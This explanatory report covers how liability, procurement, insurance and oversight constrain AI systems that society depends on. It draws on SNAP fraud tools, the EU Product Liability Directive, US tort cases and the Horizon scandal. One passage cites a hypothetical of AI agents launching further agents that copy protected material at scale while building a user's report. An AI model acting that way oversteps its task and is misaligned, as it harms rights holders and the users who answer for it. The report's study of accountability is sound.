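# Liability, procurement, insurance and public oversight as constraints on AI systems that society depends on

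## What makes an AI system part of how society coordinates, and why is it then hard to correct?

Coordination infrastructure means the shared systems through which many people and organisations match their actions, such as payments, benefits administration, emergency dispatch and the ranking of information. AI now does part of this work by scoring card payments for fraud, checking welfare claims before money goes out, and running inside software that firms sell to other firms. Societies can constrain such systems through liability, powers to stop them, procurement terms, insurance, public monitoring, and rules on who may change their objectives. All of these tools are harder to use once enough people depend on a system because, as everyone involved knows, removing it may hurt those people more than its faults do, at least in the short run.

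Benefits administration is the clearest case. About 36 million Americans receive food assistance through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) lists Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the states that have invested in AI to flag problem cases. Michigan's health department told state senators in March 2026 that its tool had reviewed 17,500 payments in three months, before they were issued. The department said the tool caught more than $150,000 of potential errors in about 1,500 reviews, or roughly $100 a review. *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union has since asked for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from second-language speakers. Caseworkers plan their day around the cases the tool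 flags, and families rely on the payments for their monthly budget.

Payment approval works faster and draws less notice. When a customer taps a card, software estimates the chance of fraud, the bank approves or declines the payment, and the shop relies on that answer to hand over the goods. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists fraud systems that freeze bank accounts among the AI systems that act without human review, and uses the term "coordination hub" for a system around which other actors orient their plans. When an account is wrongly frozen, rent and wage payments stop for people who never chose the software.

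The third example is a general-purpose model that thousands of firms rent and build into their own products, so any change to it affects all of them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access to the public one returned only on 1 July. That model had been publicly available for three days, so few firms can have built much on it. The same order three years after a model's release would be much more disruptive.

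An AI system becomes infrastructure when people other than the buyer have arranged their actions around its outputs, so that the buyer's decision to stop using it affects them too. If a company cancels transcription software it dislikes, only the company is inconvenienced. *The urban right to AI* (2026) draws the same distinction between product and infrastructure, and adds that infrastructure tends to need collective management because no single user, agency or vendor experiences all of its effects. The same model can be either, depending on where it runs. This sense of infrastructure differs somewhat from what governments mean by critical infrastructure, since something like a water pump can be critical without coordinating people's actions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) follows the EU in defining critical infrastructure as assets or systems essential to vital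 societal functions.

### Who is involved

The developer (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act) builds the model or system and can usually update it. The operator (the Act's "deployer") runs it to provide a service. The buyer pays for it and negotiates the contract. The regulator is a public authority with legal power over the others. One organisation often holds several of these roles, which makes it less clear who is responsible for what.

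Michigan's eligibility system for Medicaid, SNAP and other benefits, called Bridges, is a good example, though it is conventional software and not AI. The state owns Bridges, but the consulting firm Deloitte has developed, maintained and operated it under contracts worth roughly $768 million since 2006, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*. A Deloitte executive has said of such systems that "they're not Deloitte systems", since the agencies direct their operation. In September 2025 Michigan denied Medicaid to a woman with a disabling illness, who got her coverage in January. Her lawyer believes the denial happened because Bridges did not register her disability. She was not a party to any of the contracts. Deloitte says it has found no anomaly causing routine denials, and the state says it knows of no systemic problem. Sharma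 and Pursiainen expect autonomous systems to blur responsibility further among designers, operators and infrastructure owners.

### How dependence forms

Users or institutions depend on a system when they could stop using it only at high cost or with serious disruption. The switching cost is what an operator must spend or lose to replace the system or return to an earlier way of working. Four processes raise that cost, and they usually overlap.

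Staff can lose the skills needed to check a system's work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) formally models how people delegate to save effort, let errors through unchecked, and gradually lose the ability to judge the results. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements. Michigan had a similar problem with Bridges, except that its staff never acquired the skills. A 2010 state audit found that Michigan could not maintain and operate the system on its own because "the contractor did not transfer knowledge and skills". The original contract, worth about $70 million, grew by $50 million. Michigan says it can now run Bridges independently. Its latest contract with Deloitte, for $197.4 million, lasts until 2030.

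People also build other systems and habits around an AI system's outputs. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) lists these adaptations for AI used in software production: proprietary interfaces, particular data structures, adapted processes, acquired skills and complementary tools. Some adaptations compensate for faults. *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*, a 2024 KFF Health News investigation, found that Texas had 45 active workarounds for its Deloitte-run eligibility system in 2023, one of them nearly 14 years old. A workaround is a manual procedure designed around a fault, so whoever replaces the system must also retrain the people who use the workarounds.

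It also becomes harder to switch vendors. Twenty-five states have awarded Deloitte contracts for eligibility systems, worth at least $6 billion, far more than any competitor holds. When bidding for more work in Michigan, the firm argued that its history with Bridges made it "the ideal vendor". It was probably right, and this is a problem because each year a vendor runs a system gives it experience that no rival can acquire.

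Finally, many users come to share one model. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, note that an AI system depends on a long chain of data, model weights, cloud services and update channels, and that a compromise anywhere in it can expose otherwise independent organisations at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish common-mode failure from propagation. In a common-mode failure, one shared weakness brings down many services under similar conditions, as when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024. In propagation, the failure of one service causes the failure of the next. Common-mode failure makes correction harder than propagation does, because a firm that plans to switch to a competing supplier in an emergency may find that the supplier rents the same model.

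Knowing about a fault does not remove it. A federal judge wrote in 2024 that the eligibility system used by TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, "is flawed, and TennCare knows that it is flawed". In Kentucky, a fault that blocked a woman's application took ten months to resolve, through a change request that cost $522,455 and took more than 3,500 hours of work. When Florida asked how much work it would take to rewrite its termination notices, Deloitte estimated 28,000 hours, or 12,000 for a narrower version. The state sets aside 12,600 hours a year for all revisions. Deloitte replies that it makes some changes within a day, and that millions of people get their benefits through these systems daily. Millions of people do depend on them, which is also why nobody can simply turn one off. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access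 needed to stop a system but have no workable alternative. A fallback, meaning a tested way to keep the service at a defined minimum without the system, would provide one.

AI may loosen these ties. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm that writes its own software and rents only the underlying AI is less locked in than one that buys a finished application, because several providers offer comparable models and the code stays portable. It also predicts that lock-in will deepen where vendors embed AI in their own products. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents could map old data to the new format, test the connections and run both systems in parallel until the new one is stable. This would push switching costs towards zero where they came only from the labour of migration.

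For the programming hours in Kentucky and Florida, this is plausible. But the paper makes an exception for what it calls coordination equilibria, where each party stays because the others do, and these are common in coordination infrastructure. Even now, the cost of labour may not be what keeps states from replacing their systems. The federal government pays 90% of what states spend on developing Medicaid eligibility systems, yet states keep the old ones. The likelier obstacles are time, lost expertise and the fear of a month in which payments fail.

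### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the general problem. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough then to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Benefits agencies currently use systems at both the early and late stages. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, while staff make the decisions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. Dropping the model would be easy now, but there is little evidence of how it performs. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that earlier tools at the department disproportionately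 flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK claimants, but whether the new model does the same will be clear only after it has run on a great many claims. Bridges, by contrast, has already drawn many complaints, but its contract has years left to run.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) recommends evaluating such systems before dependence becomes difficult to reverse. This is sound, but Collingridge's dilemma implies that an early evaluation has the least evidence. Financial pressure can also shorten this early period. Under the 2025 federal tax and spending law, most states whose SNAP payment error rate reaches 6% will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the benefits themselves. The national error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of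 dollars on untested systems in response. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasting and preserving the ability to change a technology after it has spread.

### The tools, and an operator's arithmetic

Legal liability makes a party pay after harm occurs, and it deters beforehand only as far as that party expects to pay. Stopping powers let a court or agency order a halt while a system is in use. Procurement terms bind a supplier before deployment, when the buyer can still refuse to sign. Insurers price a risk before harm occurs and pay out afterward. Public monitoring collects audits and incident reports during use. Value-change governance, which also applies during use, determines who may alter what a deployed system pursues and which updates are material changes that need notice, testing or fresh approval.

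A small calculation shows where each tool bites. It is the report's own, and its numbers are invented. Let *H* be the harm a faulty system does each year, *s* the share of that harm that the operator bears, *T* the number of years until the operator would replace the system anyway, and *C* the switching cost. An operator that looks only to its own costs keeps the faulty system as long as

*s* × *H* × *T* < *C*.

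Suppose *H* is $50 million, *s* is 10%, *T* is five years and *C* is $80 million. Keeping the system costs the operator $25 million and leaving costs $80 million, so the operator keeps it. Society loses $250 million over the five years, which spending $80 million to leave would have prevented. The operator switches only if *s* rises above 32% or *C* falls below $25 million. The table holds *T* at five years and varies the rest.

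| Situation | *H* per year | *s* | *C* | *s* × *H* × *T* | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50m | 10% | $80m | $25m | Keep |
| Stronger liability | $50m | 40% | $80m | $100m | Switch |
| Exit terms and a tested fallback | $50m | 10% | $20m | $25m | Switch |
| A weaker dose of both | $50m | 20% | $45m | $50m | Switch |
| An update doubles the harm | $100m | 10% | $80m | $50m | Keep |

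Liability raises *s*, and exit terms in a contract and working fallbacks lower *C*. In the fourth row, neither measure would have been enough alone, which is a reason to judge these tools together. Insurance turns the operator's expected loss, here $5 million a year, into a yearly premium, but this changes the operator's conduct only if a safer system has a lower premium.

Monitoring matters because operators act on the harm they know about. In the second row, with *s* at 40%, an operator that has recorded only $20 million of the $50 million estimates its cost at $40 million and takes no action. Rules on changes address the last row, where an update raises society's loss to $500 million but still gives the operator no reason to act. A required test at the time of the update would at least reveal the increase. A power to stop the system takes the decision away from the operator, but the authority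 that holds it must still consider the disruption.

The calculation makes switching look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes the replacement has no faults. If the new system did half as much harm as the old one, *s* would have to exceed 64%.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, develop a fuller model in which the vendor also makes choices. The vendor decides how open to audit its system will be and how much to spend on preventing harm, and its customer then decides how closely to monitor. The vendor's expected penalty depends on evidence, some of which comes from the customer's monitoring. Switching costs make that evidence less useful to the customer. If proof of a fault would let a customer with no switching costs recover a fraction δ of its loss, a locked-in customer recovers δ/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the switching cost. (The paper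 uses *s*, which already has another meaning above.) The locked-in customer therefore monitors less, which lowers the vendor's expected penalty. The vendor then spends less on prevention while doing just enough to meet the audit standard that procurement rules require, which Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With *L* at 9 and no independent audits, it is 37%. Cutting *L* to 1 lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. They chose the parameters for illustration and did not calibrate them, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Within the model, strong enough audits work at any level of lock-in, though Burnat and Davidson warn that a captured or ceremonial audit adds little. Liability tied directly to harm also raises the vendor's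 spending, and its direct effect does not depend on how much the vendor lets others see. They treat this kind of liability as a benchmark, not a description of current law. Even under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

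## Who pays when such a system causes harm?

How much of the harm a developer or operator expects to pay for depends on who can sue, what they must prove, which losses they can recover, and whether the defendant has the money. An invented case helps to compare the rules. A developer supplies a general-purpose model, a software vendor builds an ambulance-dispatch product around it, and several hospitals run the product. The developer then updates the model, and the new version confuses streets with similar names. Ambulances in several cities drive to the wrong address, and one patient suffers brain damage while she waits.

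### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence law, a party must pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The patient could argue that a careful developer would have tested the update on real addresses and released it to one customer first. She could also argue that the vendor should not have passed the update straight through, and that the hospital should have stopped using the system after crews radioed in from the wrong streets. Each defendant can blame the other two. The defendants also hold the evidence, though laws that require audits or incident reports may force them to disclose some of it.

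Strict liability makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Courts have traditionally reserved it for activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous however carefully people do them. Ambulance dispatch exists to reduce danger, so a court would probably not extend strict liability to it, but a legislature could. The developer would then pay even if it had tested the update thoroughly. This is harsh on a careful company, but it spares the court from deciding how much testing was enough. It also makes the company weigh the harm when deciding whether to serve ambulances.

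Product liability is strict, so the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. A dispatch system that sends crews to the wrong street is plainly less safe than the public is entitled to expect. But lawmakers wrote the older statutes for physical goods, so a vendor could argue that cloud software is a service, or that its product was sound when sold and went wrong only later.

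### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and rules out both arguments. Article 4 counts software as a product. The directive also has recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting the articles. In the version that went to final adoption, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Recital 13 covers software that customers reach through the cloud or rent as a service, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Dispatch software is clearly a product under this rule. A chatbot or ranking system that gives false answers is harder to classify, because a defendant could argue that each answer is information.

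Article 11 still lets a manufacturer avoid liability if the defect probably arose after sale. But this defence does not apply if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. The vendor in the ambulance case therefore could not rely on the state of its product on the day of sale, or protect itself by leaving a dangerous fault unpatched. Under Article 7, a better version does not by itself prove the old one defective, so a company can issue a fix without conceding the case.

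The patient could sue the vendor as maker of the product and the developer as maker of a defective component. Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the full sum from either, and the two companies then divide it between themselves. The developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect lay in the vendor's design or instructions. The hospital is not liable under the Directive merely for using the software. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the system for its own use, or had substantially modified it outside the manufacturer's control and then put it into service.

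Once the patient has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents that the defendant must first compile. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Under Article 10, the court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Sending an ambulance to the wrong town would seem to qualify as such a malfunction. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

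A further presumption is aimed at systems that are hard to explain. If the patient still faces excessive technical difficulty in proving her case after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Under Recital 48, she does not have to explain how the AI system works to prove this difficulty. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption based on safety rules is currently weaker than it looks. Under Recital 46, a product that lacks legally required logging is presumed defective, and the EU's AI Act classes emergency dispatch as a high-risk use and requires such systems to keep logs. But Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for standalone systems to 2 December 2027, so until then a patient cannot use a breach of those duties to invoke the presumption.

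**Claimants and losses.** Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has taken over a person's claim, or a body acting for several injured people, may also sue. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless its owner uses it only for work, and the destruction of data that nobody uses professionally. It covers lost income that results from any of these. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination, though other laws may cover them.

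This excludes much coordination infrastructure. The ambulance patient has a claim, but a family whose rent payment fails because fraud software froze its account does not, nor does someone whom a benefits tool flags because of her nationality. A woman wrongly denied medical cover, as in Michigan, could claim under rules like these only if the lack of treatment harmed her health.

**Old systems.** The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved that date back by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the new law will apply last to the systems people already depend on most. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Where product-safety law sets no threshold,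 a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. If the dispatch product had been on sale since 2024, the patient's lawyers would have to argue that an update which mixed up street names met all these conditions, and they might well lose.

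Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. It could cover model behaviour that no known test predicts, but it would not cover confused street names, which are easy to test for. Under Recital 32, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Courts will have to reconcile the recital with the defence.

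### How far member states have got

A directive binds private companies only through national law, and most member states were late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers writing for companies that defend such claims, reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Lanphear and colleagues give the number and adoption date of the Lithuanian act, so their count is probably more accurate.

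Germany followed on 27 October, bringing the number of states to at least four. Januschewsky (2026), a blogger who builds software, reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria closed its consultation on 12 November but still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline. A patient in a state that misses the deadline would have to sue under the old national law, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording allows. She might also have a claim against the state for its delay.

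The national versions differ even though the Directive mostly forbids it. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. Germany's change matters more for shared models. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that are not parties to the case. A patient who had sued only the dispatch vendor could obtain the developer's test records, and an independent expert could examine source code or training data without giving it to the patient's side. If a third party refuses, the court may penalise it but may not presume a defect.

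Britain is moving in the same direction, but more slowly. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a Law Commission consultation, opened in October 2026, on bringing software and AI under strict liability. The final report is due in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

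In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the Product Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, subject to rebuttal, that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The proposal mattered because fault-based claims under national law can cover losses that the directive leaves out, such as discrimination and, in some countries, pure economic loss.

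The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The formal reason, given in its work programme for that year, was that it foresaw no agreement on the text. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the decision as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. When the European Parliament debated AI in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act regulates how companies build and run AI, but it gives an injured person no general right to compensation. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member interviewed that month in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), has also argued for a renewed European approach because responsibility is hard to assign along the chain of companies behind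 an AI system.

Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation, and the right to sue the defendant's liability insurer directly. If other EU states also write their own rules, the simplification will lead to up to 27 different regimes.

### The United States

American tort law is mostly state law, and it is easier to hold operators liable under it than developers. A hospital that uses an AI system already owes its patients reasonable care. Under the Restatement, a summary of the common law that judges often follow, a developer generally owes a similar duty if its conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Product liability is less certain because the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, though it lets courts treat other things as products by analogy. In 2025 a federal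 judge in Florida treated a chatbot app this way in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, allowing a bereaved mother's product claims to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

Web platforms have a defence that AI companies may lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects, for example, a search engine that links to a false article. But under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. A company whose model composes a new sentence seems to meet this description, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. AI companies can answer that their models rework what other people wrote. That argument is reasonable when a summary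 faithfully repeats someone's falsehood, but weak when the model invents one. The defence hardly matters for the ambulances, since the patient's complaint is about faulty software, not published information.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* tests this point. Wolf River, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No such lawsuit existed. The claim appeared in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, and The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) adds that the search box also suggested it. Executives tried Google's correction tools without success. The company and four of its officers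 then sued for defamation. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) puts the claimed loss at hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts.

Wolf River filed the case in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025, and it was before a federal court by July, according to Today's General Counsel's *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law’s Application to AI Hallucinations* (2025). The case does not seem to have produced a judgment against Google by mid-2026. In June 2026, a Munich court ruled for two publishing companies that an AI Overview had falsely linked to fraud. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims about a business* describes the ruling as apparently the first to hold Google directly responsible for an AI Overview. Google called the errors narrow and planned to appeal.

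German law has no Section 230, but the argument in Munich was similar. Search engines usually have some protection because their results lead to outside content that they do not own or control (ASIS International, 2026). The same reasoning appears to favour the plaintiff in Wolf River. The attorney general had sued other solar-finance companies, so Google's system seems to have attached a true story to the wrong firm. If so, no outside website made the false claim.

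### Tracing culpability through the system

Each of these cases involves one company and one visible output. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) is about AI agents that choose their own steps. In its example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI launches further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, because they have no legal personality. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool.

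They propose using the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. What the system optimises is a proxy for intent, what it could predict is a proxy for foresight, and its safety design is a proxy for the standard of care. A graph then connects developers, those who adapt the model, operators and users, so that a court can divide responsibility among them.

In the ambulance case, a court would ask whether the system had a target such as average response time, which might favour speed over checking an address. It would also ask whether the system registered low confidence in the address and sent the crew anyway, and whether it could alert a dispatcher or return to the previous version. If the vendor had switched off an alert that the developer supplied, responsibility would shift towards the vendor under the graph.

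The main objection to Mukherjee and Chang's method is that a system's features are weak evidence of what any person intended or could foresee. Training can produce a tendency that nobody chose, and experts for each side will describe the same system differently. Talk of a machine's "intent" may also help defendants blame the machine. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that legal personhood for machines could shield the people behind them. Mukherjee and Chang reply that they grant AI no personhood and examine it only to reach the human choices that shaped it. Their reply answers the worry about personhood better than the one about evidence. The method also depends on records that defendants hold, so it cannot work without disclosure rules like the EU's. Claimants have little use for the method where strict product liability applies, because they do not have to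 prove intent or carelessness.

### Where liability runs out

**Causation across many parties.** Joint liability and presumptions help less when the harm is a small increase in risk for many patients than when a patient can show that a particular ambulance went astray. Suppose the update only slows every ambulance by two minutes, and the number of survivors among 1,000 people with cardiac arrest falls from 100 to 80. The update has killed 20 people, but another 900 would have died anyway, so the chance that it killed any given one of the 920 dead is about 2%. A court that asks whether the update more probably than not caused a particular death will reject all 920 claims, and the developer will pay nothing.

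The Directive's presumption of causation might help such a claim, but the developer could rebut it with the same figures. Proportional liability would work better. If each family received about 2% of full damages, the developer would pay for 20 deaths in total. Several US states allow something similar in medical cases, where a patient can recover damages for a lost chance of survival. Proportional liability requires that someone has collected good statistics.

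**Economic loss.** American courts generally refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, partly because one failure can spread through an economy and leave a defendant liable to an unlimited number of strangers. That concern is real for a payment system, because its failure could in fact harm that many people. Other laws cover some of these losses. Wolf River can claim for its lost contracts because defamation law covers them, and data-protection and discrimination laws provide their own claims.

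Contract law can also determine who pays, though the stronger party usually writes the contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes them. It adds that the new Directive makes a company selling an agent under its own brand liable for injuries to people but not for their financial losses.

**Contractual caps.** Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. Article 15 of the Directive prevents such terms from limiting what an injured person recovers, but it does not help a hospital that has paid a patient for its own negligence and wants the vendor to contribute. If the hospital has paid $30 million and the contract caps the vendor's liability at $2 million, the vendor bears less than 7% of the loss. The usual defence of caps is that a sophisticated buyer accepts them in return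 for a lower price. This is reasonable between equals but less convincing where the buyer is already locked in, and the patient had no part in the agreement.

**Public immunity.** A public hospital or county ambulance service may be wholly or partly immune. The US federal government accepts liability for its employees' negligence but not for discretionary policy choices, which could well include the choice of a dispatch system. Many states cap what their agencies must pay. The patient can still sue the vendor, although contractors that build to a government's specifications can sometimes share its immunity. In the EU, Recital 26 extends the Directive to products made for publicly funded services, and Article 15 bars both contracts and national law from limiting liability under it. An agency that builds its own system could therefore be liable as its manufacturer, but one that buys a system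 and runs it badly can be liable only under national law. Governments eventually paid compensation in the Horizon, Robodebt and Dutch childcare-benefits affairs, after years in which victims had little success on their own.

### The judgment-proof problem

Even a claimant who wins may find that the defendant cannot pay. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that this weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a faulty update has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 million in harm, and $3 million of testing cuts the chance to 0.5%. Testing therefore reduces expected harm by $5 million, which is more than it costs. But a firm with $100 million in assets cannot lose more than that. Testing lowers its expected liability only from $1 million to $0.5 million, so it will not spend the $3 million.

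A firm needs less wealth to have a reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, testing saves the firm 0.5% of what it could lose. Under negligence, a firm that has tested properly owes nothing, so testing saves it the full 1%.

| Firm's assets | Saved by testing under strict liability | Saved by testing under negligence | Does it spend $3m? |
|---|---|---|---|
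| $100m | $0.5m | $1m | Under neither rule |
| $400m | $2m | $4m | Only under negligence |
| $700m | $3.5m | $7m | Under both |
| $1,000m or more | $5m | $10m | Under both |

Strict liability thus leads a firm to do the testing only if it has more than $600 million in assets, and negligence only if it has more than $300 million. Negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell whether the testing was adequate, which is doubtful for AI models. Both figures also hold only if every victim sues and wins. Under strict liability, even a firm rich enough to pay in full will skip the testing if it expects to pay for less than 60% of the harm, because the testing costs $3 million, which is 60% of $5 million. Each of the limits above lowers the share a firm expects to pay.

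A large developer may be able to pay while the small vendor between it and the hospitals cannot. Joint liability helps because a solvent company that may have to pay an insolvent partner's share has a reason to check that partner's work, but it does not help where the solvent company's own component was sound. The Directive also lets a manufacturer waive its right to recover from a small software supplier, which makes it easier for start-ups to sell components but reduces what they stand to lose if those components cause harm.

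Article 8 permits public compensation schemes where the liable party is insolvent. The German parliament has asked its government to consider creating a privately financed fund and requiring the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers to carry insurance. A fund pays victims, but it makes suppliers more careful only if the riskier ones contribute more.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), written by an employee of a company that underwrites AI risks, lists a related distortion called charity hazard: a firm takes less care if it expects the government to rescue it. Dependence on the firm makes a rescue more likely. A government may well rescue a failing dispatch vendor because hospitals cannot run without its software, and a vendor that foresees this has less reason to pay for testing, however large its assets are.

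## What happened when courts faced faulty automated systems in public services?

Even when the party behind a faulty system can afford to pay, victims may wait decades for a court to accept that the system was wrong. In Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, public bodies used automated systems to claim money from people who owed nothing, or far less than was claimed. None of these systems resembled current AI. Britain's Horizon was accounting software, Australia's Robodebt relied on simple division, and the Dutch tax authority combined a fairly simple risk-scoring model with harsh rules that officials applied themselves. The cases therefore provide evidence about institutions, but not about how today's models behave.

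### Horizon

In 1999 the British government began connecting about 14,000 post offices to Horizon, an accounting system from the supplier Fujitsu, as Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* recounts. Because of bugs, Horizon sometimes showed that a branch should hold more cash than it did. The Post Office then demanded the difference from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. Some paid out of their savings, while others signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could open the next morning, which exposed them to charges of false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, although it was also the supposed victim.

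Courts convicted roughly 1,000 people in the Post Office Horizon scandal between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, which summarises the first volume of the public inquiry's report. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 236 went to prison and that thousands of others wrongly faced suspension or lost their contracts. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, saw a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

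Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) dates the first Horizon errors to 1996, before the system's national launch. The later rise in convictions was a warning that required no technical knowledge to see. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999 and more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, an increase from about eight a year to more than fifty. Better accounting could in theory have caused the rise by exposing thefts that paper records had hidden, but according to Freeths, the Post Office noted the profit from the supposed shortfalls and chose not to question it. Some senior Post Office staff and Fujitsu employees knew that Horizon could make errors.

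The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. One of them, Alan Bates, later led a group of 555 who sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office had settled the case days earlier for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. The government later created a separate scheme for the 492 members of the group who had no convictions. By July 2026 the scheme had paid them £235 million, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

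Larger-scale redress followed a television drama about Bates, which more than 10 million people watched in January 2024. That May, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts total payments at about £1,731 million, to over 14,000 claimants, by 30 September 2026. Much of this money went out as fixed sums, typically £75,000 for people without convictions. A claimant who accepts a fixed sum is paid sooner because her losses aren't fully assessed, but she may settle for too little. The government has since promised an independent review for people who think they did.

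The public has paid for all this. Paul Patterson of Fujitsu told a House of Commons committee that there were "absolutely problems in the system" and repeated the company's commitment to redress, but the committee's chair pointed out that Fujitsu had set aside nothing for it. In June 2026 MPs were still urging the company to make an interim payment, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The Post Office has little prospect of recovering the money in court because its own failures contributed so much to the harm, according to Tax Policy Associates' *Do Post Office failures stop it from suing Fujitsu?* (2024), which draws on the views of commercial litigators.

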